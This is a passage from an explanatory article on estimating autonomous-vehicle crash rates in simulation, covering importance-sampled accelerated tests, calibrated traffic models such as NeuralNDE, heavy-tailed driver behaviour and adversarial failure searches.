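| 100% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.0073 | 7.3 |

With the correct driver model, all three tests give the same estimate. The 30 crashes take about 300,000 runs if 10% of drivers refuse, 60,000 if half do, and 30,000 if all do. With the faulty model, all three give an estimate about 14 times too low. More runs do not correct this, because P(x) comes from the model. After ten million runs with half the drivers refusing, the test would have produced about 5,000 crashes and the margin of error would be only 2%, but the estimate would still be about 14 times too low. If the model had dropped refusals altogether, every crash would have a weight of zero.

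The test must also give every run that could end in a crash some chance of occurring. If the vehicle sometimes crashed into drivers who yielded, a test in which no driver yielded would miss those crashes, even with a perfect model of the drivers.

### Accelerated tests on simulated and real roads

The merge has only one behaviour to make more common. On a longer drive, any surrounding vehicle could do something dangerous at any moment, but few of these moments matter. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) showed that changing selected movements on a simulated highway could speed up the estimate by several orders of magnitude. It used hand-written rules to choose the movements, whereas Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to choose them.

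At each moment, their program identifies the surrounding vehicle that poses the greatest danger. The network gives the probability that this vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Otherwise the vehicle behaves naturally, as do all the others. The reward is higher when the tests' weighted estimates vary less. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because almost all the data come from moments without danger, so Feng and colleagues remove those moments and join the dangerous ones together. In their simplest test, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

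The tested vehicle crashed about once in 6.3 million of these drives in ordinary simulated traffic and about once in 310 in the hostile traffic. The weighted results agreed with the ordinary ones for each type of crash. The number of drives needed for a margin of error of 30% fell from 190 million to about 91,000. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,400 would have been enough. The uneven weights therefore meant that the test needed about ten times as many drives, but it was still about 2,100 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

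They also tested a real car with open-source driving software on two test tracks. The tracks were empty, but the software received the positions of virtual vehicles. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for each in ordinary traffic.

The paper calls these estimates unbiased, meaning their expected value equals the value in the simulated natural traffic. Feng and colleagues argue that results in this traffic can represent real safety because they generate it entirely from recorded driving. But the bell curve at the merge also comes entirely from recorded driving, and it makes refusals 14 times too rare. The experiments are strong evidence that the acceleration works, but they do not establish how accurate the underlying driver model is.

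### A roundabout matched to its crash record

Yan and colleagues tackled the driver model itself. They used roadside sensors to record vehicles at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and trained a transformer, NeuralNDE, to predict a bell curve for each vehicle's next position. A discriminator, as in GAIL, helped to keep long rollouts realistic. But the recordings contained too few dangerous moments for the network to learn how often they end in a crash, and uncorrected rollouts had far too many crashes. The simulator therefore checks each predicted step of 0.4 seconds:

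1. If the step contains a crash, the simulator accepts it with a probability that depends on the type of crash.
2. If the simulator rejects the crash, a second network moves the vehicles to nearby positions where they do not collide.

Yan and colleagues set the acceptance probabilities by comparing simulated crashes with real ones. They first used one probability for all crashes. If a probability of 4% produced twice the real crash rate, for example, the next attempt would use 2%. They then adjusted the probability for each crash type separately, doubling it if that type's share of simulated crashes was half its share of real ones.

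In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. It also matched the shares of different crash types. These results show that the calibration worked, but they are not predictions, since Yan and colleagues adjusted the simulator to produce them. Crash severity and the distances and timing of near-misses also came close to the real distributions, and these are better evidence because the calibration did not target them directly. The crash comparisons cover only one roundabout, where all the vehicles had human drivers. Yan and colleagues note that people may behave differently around an autonomous vehicle.

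A simulator can have the correct total crash rate but the wrong proportions of drivers. Suppose that people merging onto the motorway crash in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a driver who refuses to yield, and that their overall crash rate is 1 in 10,000 merges. A simulator in which only 0.73% of drivers refuse can match that overall rate if it is calibrated so that about 14 in 1,000 refusals end in a crash. Suppose also that the vehicle being tested handles refusals badly and crashes in 5 of every 1,000.

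| | Human crashes per 10,000 merges | Tested vehicle's crashes per 10,000 merges |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 | 5 |
| Calibrated simulator | 1 | 0.37 |

The vehicle would seem almost three times as safe as human drivers in the simulator but would crash five times as often as they do on the road.

Yan and colleagues compared near-misses, which offers some protection against this error, because a simulator in which too few drivers refuse to yield should also produce too few near-misses. Their measures of yielding offer less protection, because they cover the distances and speeds at which drivers yielded but not how many drivers failed to yield.

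### Rare behaviour in models of ordinary driving

A driver model can fit nearly all of its data and still be wrong about the behaviour that leads to crashes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, studied this with recordings of human and automated vehicles from several countries. They trained a network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's next acceleration, then measured how many predicted standard deviations the real acceleration was from the mean. Instead of a bell curve, they fitted a power law:

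$$P(|\bar\sigma|>\sigma)=\Big(1+\frac{\sigma}{a}\Big)^{1/k},\qquad a>0,\;k<0.$$

The left side is the probability of a deviation larger than σ. At one German motorway site, the fitted values for acceleration along the road were a = 2.21 and k = −0.223. The power law then gives a 5.6% chance of a deviation beyond two standard deviations, close to the bell curve's 4.6%, so an engineer who checked only common behaviour might see little reason to prefer one over the other. Beyond five standard deviations, the power law gives 0.5%, while the bell curve gives about six in ten million.

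Averaged over the datasets, deviations beyond five standard deviations occurred about 71,000 times as often in the real data as the bell curve predicted. But this probably exaggerates how extreme drivers are. If the comparison is with a standard bell curve, that ratio means about 4% of real accelerations were that far out. No distribution can have more than 4% of its values beyond five of its own standard deviations, so the network had probably underestimated the spread in some datasets. Chen and colleagues also report that their power law produces realistic crash rates in simulation without later correction. Even so, a better distribution for momentary accelerations doesn't by itself produce a driver who keeps refusing to yield for three seconds.

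Other researchers add the missing behaviour explicitly. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that standard models of car-following and lane-changing cannot produce realistic crashes, because they were designed for driving without crashes. It gives each simulated driver a small probability, at every step, of ignoring other vehicles, traffic lights or signs for a while. It uses five years of Michigan crash data to set how often these lapses occur, so that the rate, types and locations of simulated crashes match the real ones.

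*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains how such a calibration works. The calibration assumes the crash rate from each kind of lapse is proportional to the probability of that lapse. This is reasonable when one driver's lapse is enough to cause a crash. If a crash requires two drivers to be inattentive at once, doubling the probability of a lapse makes that crash four times as common, so the calibration may need several rounds.

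Close encounters can be hard to reproduce even with a very simple population of drivers. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* trained its model on traffic from SUMO, whose drivers follow hand-written rules. In simulations of more than an hour, the model reproduced speeds and travel times much better than an earlier model and greatly reduced red-light violations, but the paper lists the realism of close encounters as its main open problem.

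### Searching for failures

Engineers can search directly for a vehicle's weaknesses without reproducing how often each behaviour occurs in real traffic. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a network to control the eight vehicles nearest to the tested one, with a reward of 20 for every crash and no penalty for unlikely behaviour. In one result, a vehicle ahead cut in from the right while two others closed in from behind on either side, surrounding the tested vehicle.

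Such searches are fast, and they work even when the traffic model has lost a behaviour, because an engineer can add it by hand. In a method of this kind that Zhang and colleagues describe as the industry standard, safety engineers design a type of situation, such as a sudden cut-in, and a program varies details like the distance at which it begins and how aggressive the driver is. Waabi's researchers produced 333 test situations from 25 such designs and used them alongside ordinary recordings to train and evaluate their simulated drivers.

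An unrestricted search can produce a group of drivers hostile enough to hit almost any vehicle, and engineers learn little about the software from a crash that nobody could have avoided. The movements leading up to the crash may also be unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares generated crashes with real ones and finds that real vehicles brake harder and harder as the collision approaches. In two earlier generators, the hostile vehicles mostly kept accelerating into the tested one. Software that learned to escape such attackers might be poorly prepared for a driver who notices the danger late and brakes. The paper's own generator, CrashSim, reproduces the braking.

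A search also doesn't measure the crash rate, because the number of failures it finds depends on how long it runs and how good its method is. It might find one crash with a driver who refuses to yield and another with three drivers who surround the vehicle. The search results alone don't show which failure matters more. Simulating traffic with a realistic mix of drivers would show that the first happens, for example, once in 10,000 merges and the second perhaps never in the life of the vehicle, so the engineer would know which to fix first.

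Each method can be used to check the other. If a search finds a crash that experienced drivers consider ordinary, but the traffic model gives it a weight close to zero, the traffic model is probably wrong.
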